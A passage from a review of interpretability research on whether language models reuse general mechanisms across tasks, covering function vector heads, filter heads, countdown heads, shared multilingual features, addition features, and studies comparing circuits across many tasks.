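$A$ is the set of heads and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. If researchers add the vector for capitals to the residual stream on a prompt without examples, the model tends to answer with capitals. The mechanism therefore takes a set of examples as input and produces a vector that determines which task the later layers carry out.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score and found no overlap in seven of the models and only 5–15% overlap in the rest. But the two scores are correlated, since function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. This correlation had made earlier ablation studies misleading. Switching off the top induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks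 with examples, but when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, the reduction in models above a billion parameters was about as small as from switching off random heads. Switching off function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

So function vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from examples, at least in models of this size. Induction heads still matter more for the measure used in 2022, though the difference becomes less clear as models grow.

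Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads started as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. They speculated that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training models with much less incentive to copy. During training, they ignored the model's error on the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. The resulting one-billion-parameter model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Yet on 34 tasks that require new answers instead of copied ones, it averaged 19.5%,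 compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers also made sure that the right answer did not appear among the examples, it averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Function vector heads still formed, and the model still depended on them. A strong copying mechanism is therefore not a necessary stage, although some copying ability survived and both models were weak at these tasks.

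Function vector heads serve many tasks, but which heads matter most depends partly on how a task is stated. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tasks in two forms, as examples and as a written instruction. Of the 20 most influential heads for each form, only four were shared in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, and seven in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion. Adding the function vectors from both forms usually worked better than adding just one, though for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both.

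A function vector only identifies the task, such as naming a country's capital. Other parts of the model have to produce "Cairo" from "Egypt", and they could use a separate stored fact for each country.

### Filter heads

Many programming languages have a "filter" function, which takes a list and a condition and returns the items that meet the condition. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found attention heads in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that do something very similar. A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, and then asks for the fruit. Earlier layers have already added information about what each item is. At the last token, a filter head's query represents the condition "is a fruit". This query matches the peach's key best, so the head attends to the peach and the model names it.

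To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues saved the query from a prompt that asked for a fruit and put it into another prompt, which had a different list and asked for a vehicle. If the query represents the condition, the model should now name the fruit in the second list. Moving the query of a single head often had too little effect, because other filter heads and backup mechanisms counteracted the change, so they trained a mask to select a small set of heads to patch together. When they patched the 79 selected heads, fewer than 2% of the total, the model named the fruit in 86% of cases. It never did so when they patched 79 random heads or 79 induction heads, and almost never with 79 function vector heads.

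The transfer still worked 80% of the time when Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts whose lists contained no item that met the condition. This is evidence against the alternative that the query represents a particular answer, such as a plum, and matches whatever in the new list is most like it. Adding queries together also combined their conditions. The sum of a "fruit" query and a "vehicle" query made the model select a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

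The same heads worked for lists in other formats and languages, and for some other conditions. Heads that the researchers had found using kinds of object also transferred a condition about people's professions 84% of the time, compared with 58% for the country a landmark is in, 50% for nationality and 4% for rhyme. Adding an instruction at the start of the prompt to recall the people's nationalities raised the rate for nationality to 63%. Filter heads seem able to select only by properties that other parts of the model have already retrieved. This is close to Samuels's library, because a general operation draws on specialised knowledge.

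Sen Sharma and colleagues then located the heads that mattered for each of six tasks and switched them off, using only prompts that the intact model had answered correctly:

| Task | Heads switched off | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item that fits | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the item that fits | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first item that fits | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
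| Name the last item that fits | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the items that fit | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any item fits | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The first four tasks depend heavily on filter heads, and heads that the researchers found using one of these tasks mostly worked for the other three. But the last two tasks, counting and checking whether any item fits, hardly depend on filter heads. This is surprising, because a programmer would probably use the same filter function for all six. Counting shares something with selection, since heads found using the counting task partly worked for selecting items, but heads found using selection failed at counting. The model seems to use an entirely different method to check whether any item fits.

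The 0.4% in the second row is too low to reflect only a failure to select. One of the prompts for this task had six options, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Switching off these heads probably also disrupted something else, such as answering with a letter.

The model uses a different mechanism when the question comes before the list. Moving the queries then has almost no effect, and the model can instead check each item as it processes the list and mark the ones that fit. Sen Sharma and colleagues erased these marks by replacing the model's activity at each item with its activity on the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but only to 96% when it came last. When they added the mark to a wrong answer in question-first prompts, the model tended to choose that answer. The intact model was right 99.3% of the time in either order, so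 the two mechanisms could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

### Countdown heads

Some tasks require a model to keep track of how much it has left to write. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". When the requested length was below 11 words, the model almost always matched it exactly.

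To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the length requested, such as seven words and ten. They stopped the ten-word sentence after six words and replaced the model's activity at the token "-word" in the prompt with its activity on the seven-word version. The logit of "telescope" rose sharply, as if the sentence were due to end. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 but not later, so attention heads in layer 18 presumably collect the length.

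Only three heads in that layer produced a noticeable output from the "-word" token. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another around the middle and the third just before the end, and their combined output grows as the end approaches. Each head compares a key representing the target length with a query representing the current position. The closer the match, the more strongly the head signals that the end is near.

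The target can also be implicit. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model strings of random characters, all of the same length and enclosed in backticks. After two strings of 30 to 50 characters, the model normally predicted a third of the same length. When they replaced the activity at the closing backticks with activity from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The model also represents lengths in much the same way whether the units are words, characters or the letters of a DNA sequence. A length in one unit matched a proportional length in another ($r^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97).

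To look for other uses, they built a detector for the typical output of layer 18's attention near the end of a sentence, and ran it on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and 5,000 chatbot conversations. It responded strongly near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables. It also responded in haikus, rounded numbers and a sequence of coin tosses. Because tweets have a maximum length, the model can infer a target length once it recognises a tweet.

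The evidence is much weaker for these wider uses than for sentences. Experiments with sentences and strings showed where the model stores the length, and the researchers then identified the heads from the size of their outputs and the match between keys and queries. For tweets, tables and haikus, the only evidence is the detector's response. The detector measures the layer's combined attention output, so other heads could contribute to it. Nobody tested whether the model would lose its place in a table without the three heads.

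Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found the same geometric arrangement of lengths and positions in a mechanism that determines where to break lines in text of fixed width. Two separately trained models may therefore have learned the same solution for different tasks.

### Rules that apply to any tokens

An abstract rule can apply to words that have never appeared together. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern made of random tokens, such as "lamp tree lamp" and "fork moon fork", followed by "cup sand". The right answer is "cup", because the pattern is ABA. They also tested ABB patterns. The model was right 95% of the time, and it could hardly have done this by relying on familiar associations between the words.

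Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within an example and represent each by its role (A or B).
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the role that comes next. They continue a pattern as induction heads do, but the pattern consists of roles instead of tokens.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the token that has the predicted role in the unfinished example and copy it.

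The main test used pairs of examples such as "lamp tree lamp" and "tree lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. When the researchers copied the activity of the relevant heads from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt, the model's answer shifted towards the token with role B. Since the final tokens were identical, the copied activity must have carried the role. Switching off the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. With low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

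This mechanism works on arbitrary tokens, but the experiments cover only two rules. The scores for symbolic induction heads correlated at 0.82 with the scores for function vector heads, and at only 0.13 with those for ordinary induction heads. Many of the heads that complete an ABA pattern therefore probably also help with tasks like naming capitals. The representations are not perfectly abstract, because they keep some information about the particular tokens. This might help explain why models reason better about some content than other content.

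*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on this kind of task also develop symbol abstraction heads. These models were trained on only one task, so finding such heads in a model does not by itself show that the model uses them for many tasks.

### Concepts shared across languages

In a 2025 article on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for the operation (finding an opposite), the concept (small size) and the language, and they could replace each separately. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for opposites with features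 for synonyms produced a synonym, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym features had to be about four times their normal strength before the answer changed, so the experiment probably left out part of the mechanism.

To find out how common it is for languages to share features, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs about many subjects with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and much higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts. English still has a special status, because the shared features have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

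MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025) reports that Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that models give similar internal representations to inputs with the same meaning, including code, arithmetic, images and audio. The researchers could predictably change what a model wrote in another language by intervening with English text in its middle layers.

Shared representations don't establish that a mechanism is general, because many narrow mechanisms could use the same representation. The experiment with opposites is better evidence for a general mechanism because the operation itself carried over between languages, but it tested only a simple task in three languages.

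### Narrow number facts in wide use

Of Claude 3.5 Haiku's two pathways for addition, one is approximate. For 36 + 59, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other handles only the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95. (When asked, the model said it had carried the 1.)

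The feature for adding 6 and 9 is very narrow in content, covering one entry in a table of single-digit sums. But Anthropic's researchers found it active in a wide range of texts where nobody had written out a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. In a financial table, the feature was active where costs rose by a constant amount. Most surprisingly, it was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the citation's publication year, 1995.

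When the researchers suppressed the feature in the citation example, the predicted year changed. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given $(4+5)\times 3$, the features for $4+5$ push it towards answering 9, but other features that respond to the form of the expression cause the model to multiply the 9 by 3, and it answers 27.

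Each of these features therefore has narrow content but serves many tasks. Together, they resemble the addition table that people memorise, and the model uses them wherever a task requires addition. This differs from a bag of heuristics in which each rule applies to only one kind of problem.

Feucht and colleagues tested reuse more directly in Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving six places around it. All the neurons that matter for months and weekdays are among the 28 that the model uses for plain addition, as are 25 of the 26 that matter for hours.

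Feucht and colleagues also copied the relevant activity from the question about August into an unrelated sum. The model tended to write 14 (or sometimes 114), and never the name of a month. When they copied activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. They also copied activity from questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of these transfers, the copied activity produced the correct sum, in this case 30, so in those cases the adder had worked but the conversion back to a month had failed.

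This is close to the one-adder model, with separate converters for months, weekdays and hours. But the experiments tested only one language model, and only on questions that count forwards, so they don't show whether it uses the same neurons to count backwards, such as to find the month four months before July.

### From reuse to generality

These studies usually cover few tasks. Filter heads were important in four tasks out of six. Even if those six were a random sample of everything people do with lists, the 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks in which these heads are important would be about 22% to 96%. Studies of function vectors use more tasks, about 35 to 50, but most of these tasks ask for a short answer to a short input, so they provide little evidence about whether the same heads help a model write an essay in the style of three examples.

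How researchers choose tasks matters even more. Sen Sharma and colleagues built all six of their tasks around filtering, so the two failures are more informative than the four successes. For countdown heads and the addition feature, researchers searched a large body of text for places where the mechanism was active. This is a good way to discover unexpected uses, such as journal citations, which hardly anyone would have thought to test, but it finds only successes. Dunefsky and colleagues then picked out the examples that interested them, so their list shows how varied the uses may be, but not what proportion of tasks with a length limit depend on the heads. To estimate that proportion, researchers would have to choose the tasks first and then switch the heads off.

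A head can also appear to have a function it lacks. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) identified four heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to detect whether a word had already appeared in the text. One of them gave more false alarms as the number of different words increased, like a memory filling up, but the texts with more different words were also longer. When Balogh kept every text at 200 tokens, this head gave a false alarm every time, even with only five different words, because it attended to everything that came before. The other three passed this test, but switching them off also affected how the model processed new words, so they seem to have other functions too.

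Moving activity between tasks is a better test of whether a part does the same job in each. But it shows only that the model *can* use the activity, not that it normally does. For instance, when a question comes before the list, the model mainly uses the marks on the items. Its filter heads still carry the condition to some extent, though, and moving their queries from these prompts into prompts where the question comes last worked 40% of the time.

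Ablation can also understate a mechanism's role, because other parts of the model may take over when researchers switch it off. Such a backup could account for some of the 89.8% accuracy in counting, in which case filter heads do more in the intact model than the table suggests. This is less likely for the question of whether any item fits, because transferring queries also had little effect there.

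## Comparing the circuits of many tasks

Studying one mechanism doesn't show whether it is typical of the model. To find out how much tasks share, researchers identify a circuit for each of several tasks and compare them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One is indirect object identification, such as finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The other, Colored Objects, is naming the colour of one of several objects described in the prompt, such as an orange textbook and a red puzzle. The tasks share little vocabulary, but both require the model to pick the right word from several in the prompt and copy it. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuits belonged to both, and interventions on them indicated that the model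 used largely the same process for both tasks.

The 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how much two unrelated tasks would share. Li and Subramani raise this objection to several studies of reuse. Tasks can also share only their last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests whether heads that matter for a task written in symbols also matter when it is written in ordinary language. It finds partial reuse but notes that both versions require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might produce the answer rather than process the evidence.

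### Components are much the same for every task

Li and Subramani included unrelated tasks. They studied two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice version of the colour question, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. Their five models had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They scored each part's importance with integrated gradients, the averaged version of the gradient estimate, and with relevance patching, which alters the gradient calculation so that each layer passes on all the credit it receives. They did all this twice, once for components and once for single neurons:

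| Measure | Scoring method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: share of one prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of the prompts (median) | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Specificity (mean, in percentage points) | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 29.4 |
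| | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits found with integrated gradients look good by the usual standards, because they recur from prompt to prompt and removing them does far more harm than removing random components. But removing the circuit for science questions harms performance on addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does.

The average specificity of 5.4 points for relevance patching is less informative, because those component circuits had a necessity of only 0.11, and a circuit that hardly matters to its own task can't be very specific to it. The average also combines about 13 points in the two Gemma models with close to zero in the other three.

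Most of the overlap between tasks' circuits comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a circuit made of the top 10% contains about 24. When integrated gradients is used to rank the components, nearly all of those 24 are MLP blocks, whatever the task. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so the circuits for two tasks can hardly differ. The circuits for logic and for indirect object identification were identical.

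Attention heads vary more across tasks than MLP blocks do. In Llama-3.2-3B, each circuit contains roughly 30 to 45 heads and 16 to 28 of the 28 MLP blocks. All six circuits share fourteen blocks and three heads. One of these heads directs 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which provides little information for an answer. Another attends to the words or numbers each task requires, such as the digits in a sum or the names in a sentence about Mary and John. This head may be a general mechanism for collecting relevant words, but Li and Subramani measured only where it attends, not what information it passes on.

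Addition is an exception to the overall pattern. Li and Subramani compared its circuit with each of the others and ablated the components that only addition used. The model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each remaining task, ablating the components exclusive to its circuit harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself.

### Neurons differ between tasks and between prompts

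Switching off a task's own neuron circuit lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than switching off another task's circuit. Most pairs of circuits shared few neurons, with an overlap of at most 0.19. The only exception was the pair for the two sets of science questions, which had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56.

Neuron circuits have low consistency, but the neurons that do recur across prompts are not there by chance. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each prompt, so if the ranking were random, each neuron would appear for about a tenth of the prompts and practically none would appear for half. The recurring neurons make up about 1% of those in Gemma 2 2B, yet ablating them does a great deal of damage. Many of the other neurons may have made the top 10% without mattering much, though neurons were far less consistent than components at every cut-off.

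A collection of narrow rules would produce some of the variation. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 should matter for 226 − 68 but not for 21 + 17. It would be specific to arithmetic but appear in the circuits for only a minority of arithmetic problems.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with features in Gemma 2 2B. They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a model's activity using a few features from a large dictionary. Specificity was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, while component circuits had none. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size. Features were only slightly more consistent than neurons on most tasks, but on addition, consistency rose from 4% to 41%. This would fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's clocks, because the same clock could be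 useful for every sum even if different neurons read it each time.

In indirect object identification, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Yet ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. A part can therefore recur in every example of a task without performing the computation that distinguishes the task.

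### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Six tasks are too few to show how a model groups its skills. Han and colleagues studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They divided the tasks into four domains: language (such as choosing between "is" and "are"), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether charcoal absorbs or reflects light) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels after winning a competition).

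For every task, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each MLP neuron with a gradient estimate like Li and Subramani's and kept the top 0.1%, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model.

Average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. To test whether the neurons matter causally, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and interfered with them while the model did another. For 86 + 15, for instance, they gave those neurons the activity they would have had on 86 + 16. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the neurons came from a task in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from another domain. The table breaks this down by the domain that supplied the neurons:

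| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

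On a prediction drawn from Fodor's view of general thought, the circuits for reasoning tasks should not form distinct groups. All six models showed the same pattern, which counts against that prediction.

However, the overall averages mostly describe formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Nine of those tasks are kinds of arithmetic, including the same sums in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average same-domain loss would be about 19 points. Social reasoning is the weakest case. Its tasks lost 7.9 points when Han and colleagues interfered with neurons from other social tasks and 3.7 points when they interfered with neurons from other domains, a difference that was not statistically significant.

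Even within a domain, the overlap is only 12.9%, which means two typical tasks share about 23% of their top neurons. The numbers better fit many small, partly connected mechanisms that fall into four families, so calling them "four modules" would be misleading.

The 3.0% overlap between domains is also well above chance. It is roughly 60 times the overlap of about 0.05% expected between two random selections of 0.1% of a model's neurons. At this level, about 6% of a task's top neurons are also among the top neurons of a typical task in another domain. These shared neurons are the obvious place to look for general mechanisms in the MLP blocks, although some may only help to produce an answer in the required form.

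### How the size of the unit changes the answer

Li and Subramani found component circuits that were almost interchangeable, while Han and colleagues found groups of neurons that were largely separate. Much of this apparent conflict arises because components are larger units than neurons. Llama 3.1 70B, which Han and colleagues studied, has 80 MLP blocks with 28,672 neurons each. The top 0.1% is about 2,300 neurons, or 29 per block if they are spread evenly. Two tasks could therefore both use every block without sharing any neurons, like the three separate adders in the same four blocks.

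Han and colleagues' models come fairly close to this arrangement. The important neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language also has many in the early layers. Switching off whole blocks in the middle and late layers would therefore damage all four domains. Where both studies examine neurons, they find that tasks depend on largely different ones.

The cut-off has a similar effect. When Han and colleagues widened their selection, the contrast between domains faded:

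| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

In Qwen2.5-32B, interfering with the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% raised the loss in other domains from 2 points to nearly 17. Larger selections overlap more by chance, but that explains only part of the change. The neurons that matter most to a task are also the most specialised, while less influential ones serve a wider range of tasks. A researcher can therefore make the same model look more or less specialised by moving the cut-off.

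The two studies differ in more than granularity. Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across the prompts of a single task. Han and colleagues did not test this but instead added up each neuron's scores over all the prompts, so a neuron could make the top 0.1% by mattering a great deal in only a few prompts. Each of the four groups could therefore consist of many narrow rules. The studies also used models of different sizes, and Li and Subramani allow that larger models may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

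### Grammar compared with reasoning and knowledge

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle used a third kind of unit, the connection between two components. They compared formal language skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word, with what they call functional skills, such as recalling a capital or tracking which object is in which box. They tested five tasks of each kind on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They added connections to each circuit until it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, rather than keeping a fixed share of the parts. On average, the circuits contained from 0.71% of the model's connections for verb agreement to 3.00% for Colored Objects.

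The formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with each other (a median of 0.15) than with the functional ones (0.11), which also had a median overlap of 0.11 with each other. If these models had a single language system, the formal circuits should have overlapped heavily with each other and very little with the functional ones. Overlap was higher in some smaller groups of tasks. It was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. It averaged 0.27 among Merullo and colleagues' two tasks and the task about boxes, so the similarity they found in GPT-2 Medium also appears in newer models.

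The parts common to every circuit were again mostly MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every circuit, joined by connections that run from the first layers to the last. They call this an "MLP backbone". It probably does more than prepare the input, since it isn't confined to the early layers. When they removed the connections common to all circuits from the comparison, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. So pairs of tasks also share connections that not every task uses.

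To check whether functional tasks overlap with formal ones only because the prompts are in English, they also added two tasks without sentences: sums written in symbols, and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, only slightly less than the circuits for functional tasks written in words.

A different measure gave more support for a division between formal and functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks, as Rai and colleagues did, replacing all activity outside the circuit with activity from a prompt that had a different answer. The median formal circuit scored 0.11 on another formal task, and functional circuits scored 0.14 on each other's tasks, while circuits tested on the opposite kind of task scored only 0.01 to 0.05. When Hanna and colleagues grouped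 the tasks by these scores, all the formal ones fell into one cluster, and the division was even clearer when they used smaller or larger units than connections. But a score of 0.11 means that a circuit for one grammar task recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

These results are closer to Han and colleagues' than they first appear. Hanna and colleagues' median overlaps of 0.15 and 0.11 have a ratio of about 1.4, the same ratio Han and colleagues found when they selected the top 5% of neurons. The sharp separation of language in Han and colleagues' main results depends on looking only at the most influential neurons, and perhaps also on using much larger models.

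### Five heads for mathematics

Some attention heads seem more specific than Li and Subramani's component circuits would suggest. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that a model needs for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. Switching heads off one at a time would take 1,024 tests in Llama 3.1 8B. They instead switched off random groups of heads and fitted the equation

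$$y_i \approx \beta_0+\sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's accuracy in test $i$, $\beta_0$ is its normal accuracy, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was off in that test and 0 otherwise. The unknown $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from losing head $j$. The fitting procedure assumes that only a few heads matter and sets most of the $x_j$ to zero, so about 100 tests can be enough. The equation also assumes that the effects of losing several heads add up.

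In that model, switching off the top five mathematics heads lowered accuracy on school word problems by 40.6 points, but lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the loss on word problems ranged from 23 to 61 points. The losses for the other skills also varied widely, from 7 to 49 points for programming and from 22 to 80 for swearing.

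These results are compatible with Li and Subramani's. Bair and colleagues left every MLP block intact, and MLP blocks were the main reason that component circuits for different tasks looked alike. Addition was also the only task for which Li and Subramani found task-specific components. Bair and colleagues also first filtered out heads they call universal. Removing one of these, a head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general benchmarks, and the model often repeated itself. So the model has both general and task-specific heads, and the remaining heads were specific partly because the general ones had been filtered out.

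"Mathematics heads" may also be too broad a name. Two of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B account for about 35 of the 40.6 points. Both belong to Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit, where one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing them lowers scores on word problems, but lowers scores on plain arithmetic more. They could be heads for moving numbers, which would make them narrow in content but still useful for recipes, timetables and invoices. The general benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so they provide little evidence about such uses.

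The five heads are not a complete mechanism either. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly. The rest of the computation may happen in parts of the model that every task uses.

In smaller models, a shared question format can look like a shared skill. Bair and colleagues tested Llama models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the same one or two heads accounted for most of the effect in all three subjects. Disabling just one of them reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on these questions and on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Bair and colleagues concluded that such heads probably handle multiple-choice questions that test knowledge. They found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model. Someone who tested only the three hazardous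 subjects might have thought the heads held dangerous knowledge, a mistake that would mislead anyone trying to remove that knowledge.

### What pairs of prompts can miss

Li and Subramani, Han and colleagues, and Hanna and colleagues all find important parts by comparing two prompts. A part's score is proportional to the change in its activity between the prompts, so a part that is equally active on both scores zero, however much the model's output depends on it. For example, a neuron that represents addition would probably be equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so the method would miss it.

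Han and colleagues' main ablation also can't detect a neuron whose activity is the same on both prompts, because replacing its activity on one prompt with its activity on the other changes nothing. They also tried setting neurons to zero or to their average activity, but only neurons that the scores had already selected. This is a serious limitation for a study of generality, because the method is most likely to miss mechanisms that do the same thing on every prompt.

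The problem is worse for neurons than for whole components. A neuron's activity is a single number, which can easily be the same for both prompts in a pair, whereas an MLP block outputs a vector with thousands of entries, some of which will almost always differ. Using pairs of prompts may therefore make neuron circuits look more specialised than they are, without having the same effect on circuits of whole components.

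What a circuit represents also depends on how the prompts differ. For the science questions, Li and Subramani's second prompt only reorders the answers, so that the right answer has a different letter. Neurons that store the relevant science may be about equally active on both prompts, so these circuits probably have more to do with matching an answer to its letter than with science. With relevance patching, the component circuits for the science questions overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86 with the circuit for the colour question, which also has lettered answers.

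Han and colleagues' method has two further limitations. They scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, although a model may do much of its computation on earlier tokens. They also studied no attention heads, which leaves out induction heads, function vector heads and filter heads, some of the best candidates for general mechanisms. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the four domains use the same heads to bring information to their separate neurons.

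Their choice of ablation also makes the neurons seem more indispensable than they are. Giving a neuron its activity from the other prompt doesn't just remove information. It pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared three methods in Qwen2.5-32B:

| Domain | Activity from the other prompt | Average activity | Zero activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
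| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

These are losses on other tasks in the same domain. Losses in other domains were smaller with every method, so the tasks still group by domain. But when the neurons are merely switched off, the model keeps most of its ability. Apparently, either the rest of the network can compensate, or each task depends mainly on neurons that the other tasks in its domain don't share.

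### Reasoning or subject matter

Tasks in the same domain also tend to be about the same things. Physical problems mention charcoal and bathwater, while social problems mention friends and embarrassment. The groups might therefore reflect vocabulary rather than separate mechanisms for each kind of reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters that can represent the meanings of such words but can't solve most of the problems. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model preferred the right answer to both, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. GPT-2 small got 77% of the language pairs right, but only 3–9% of the pairs in the other domains. It did worse than chance in those domains because it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts.

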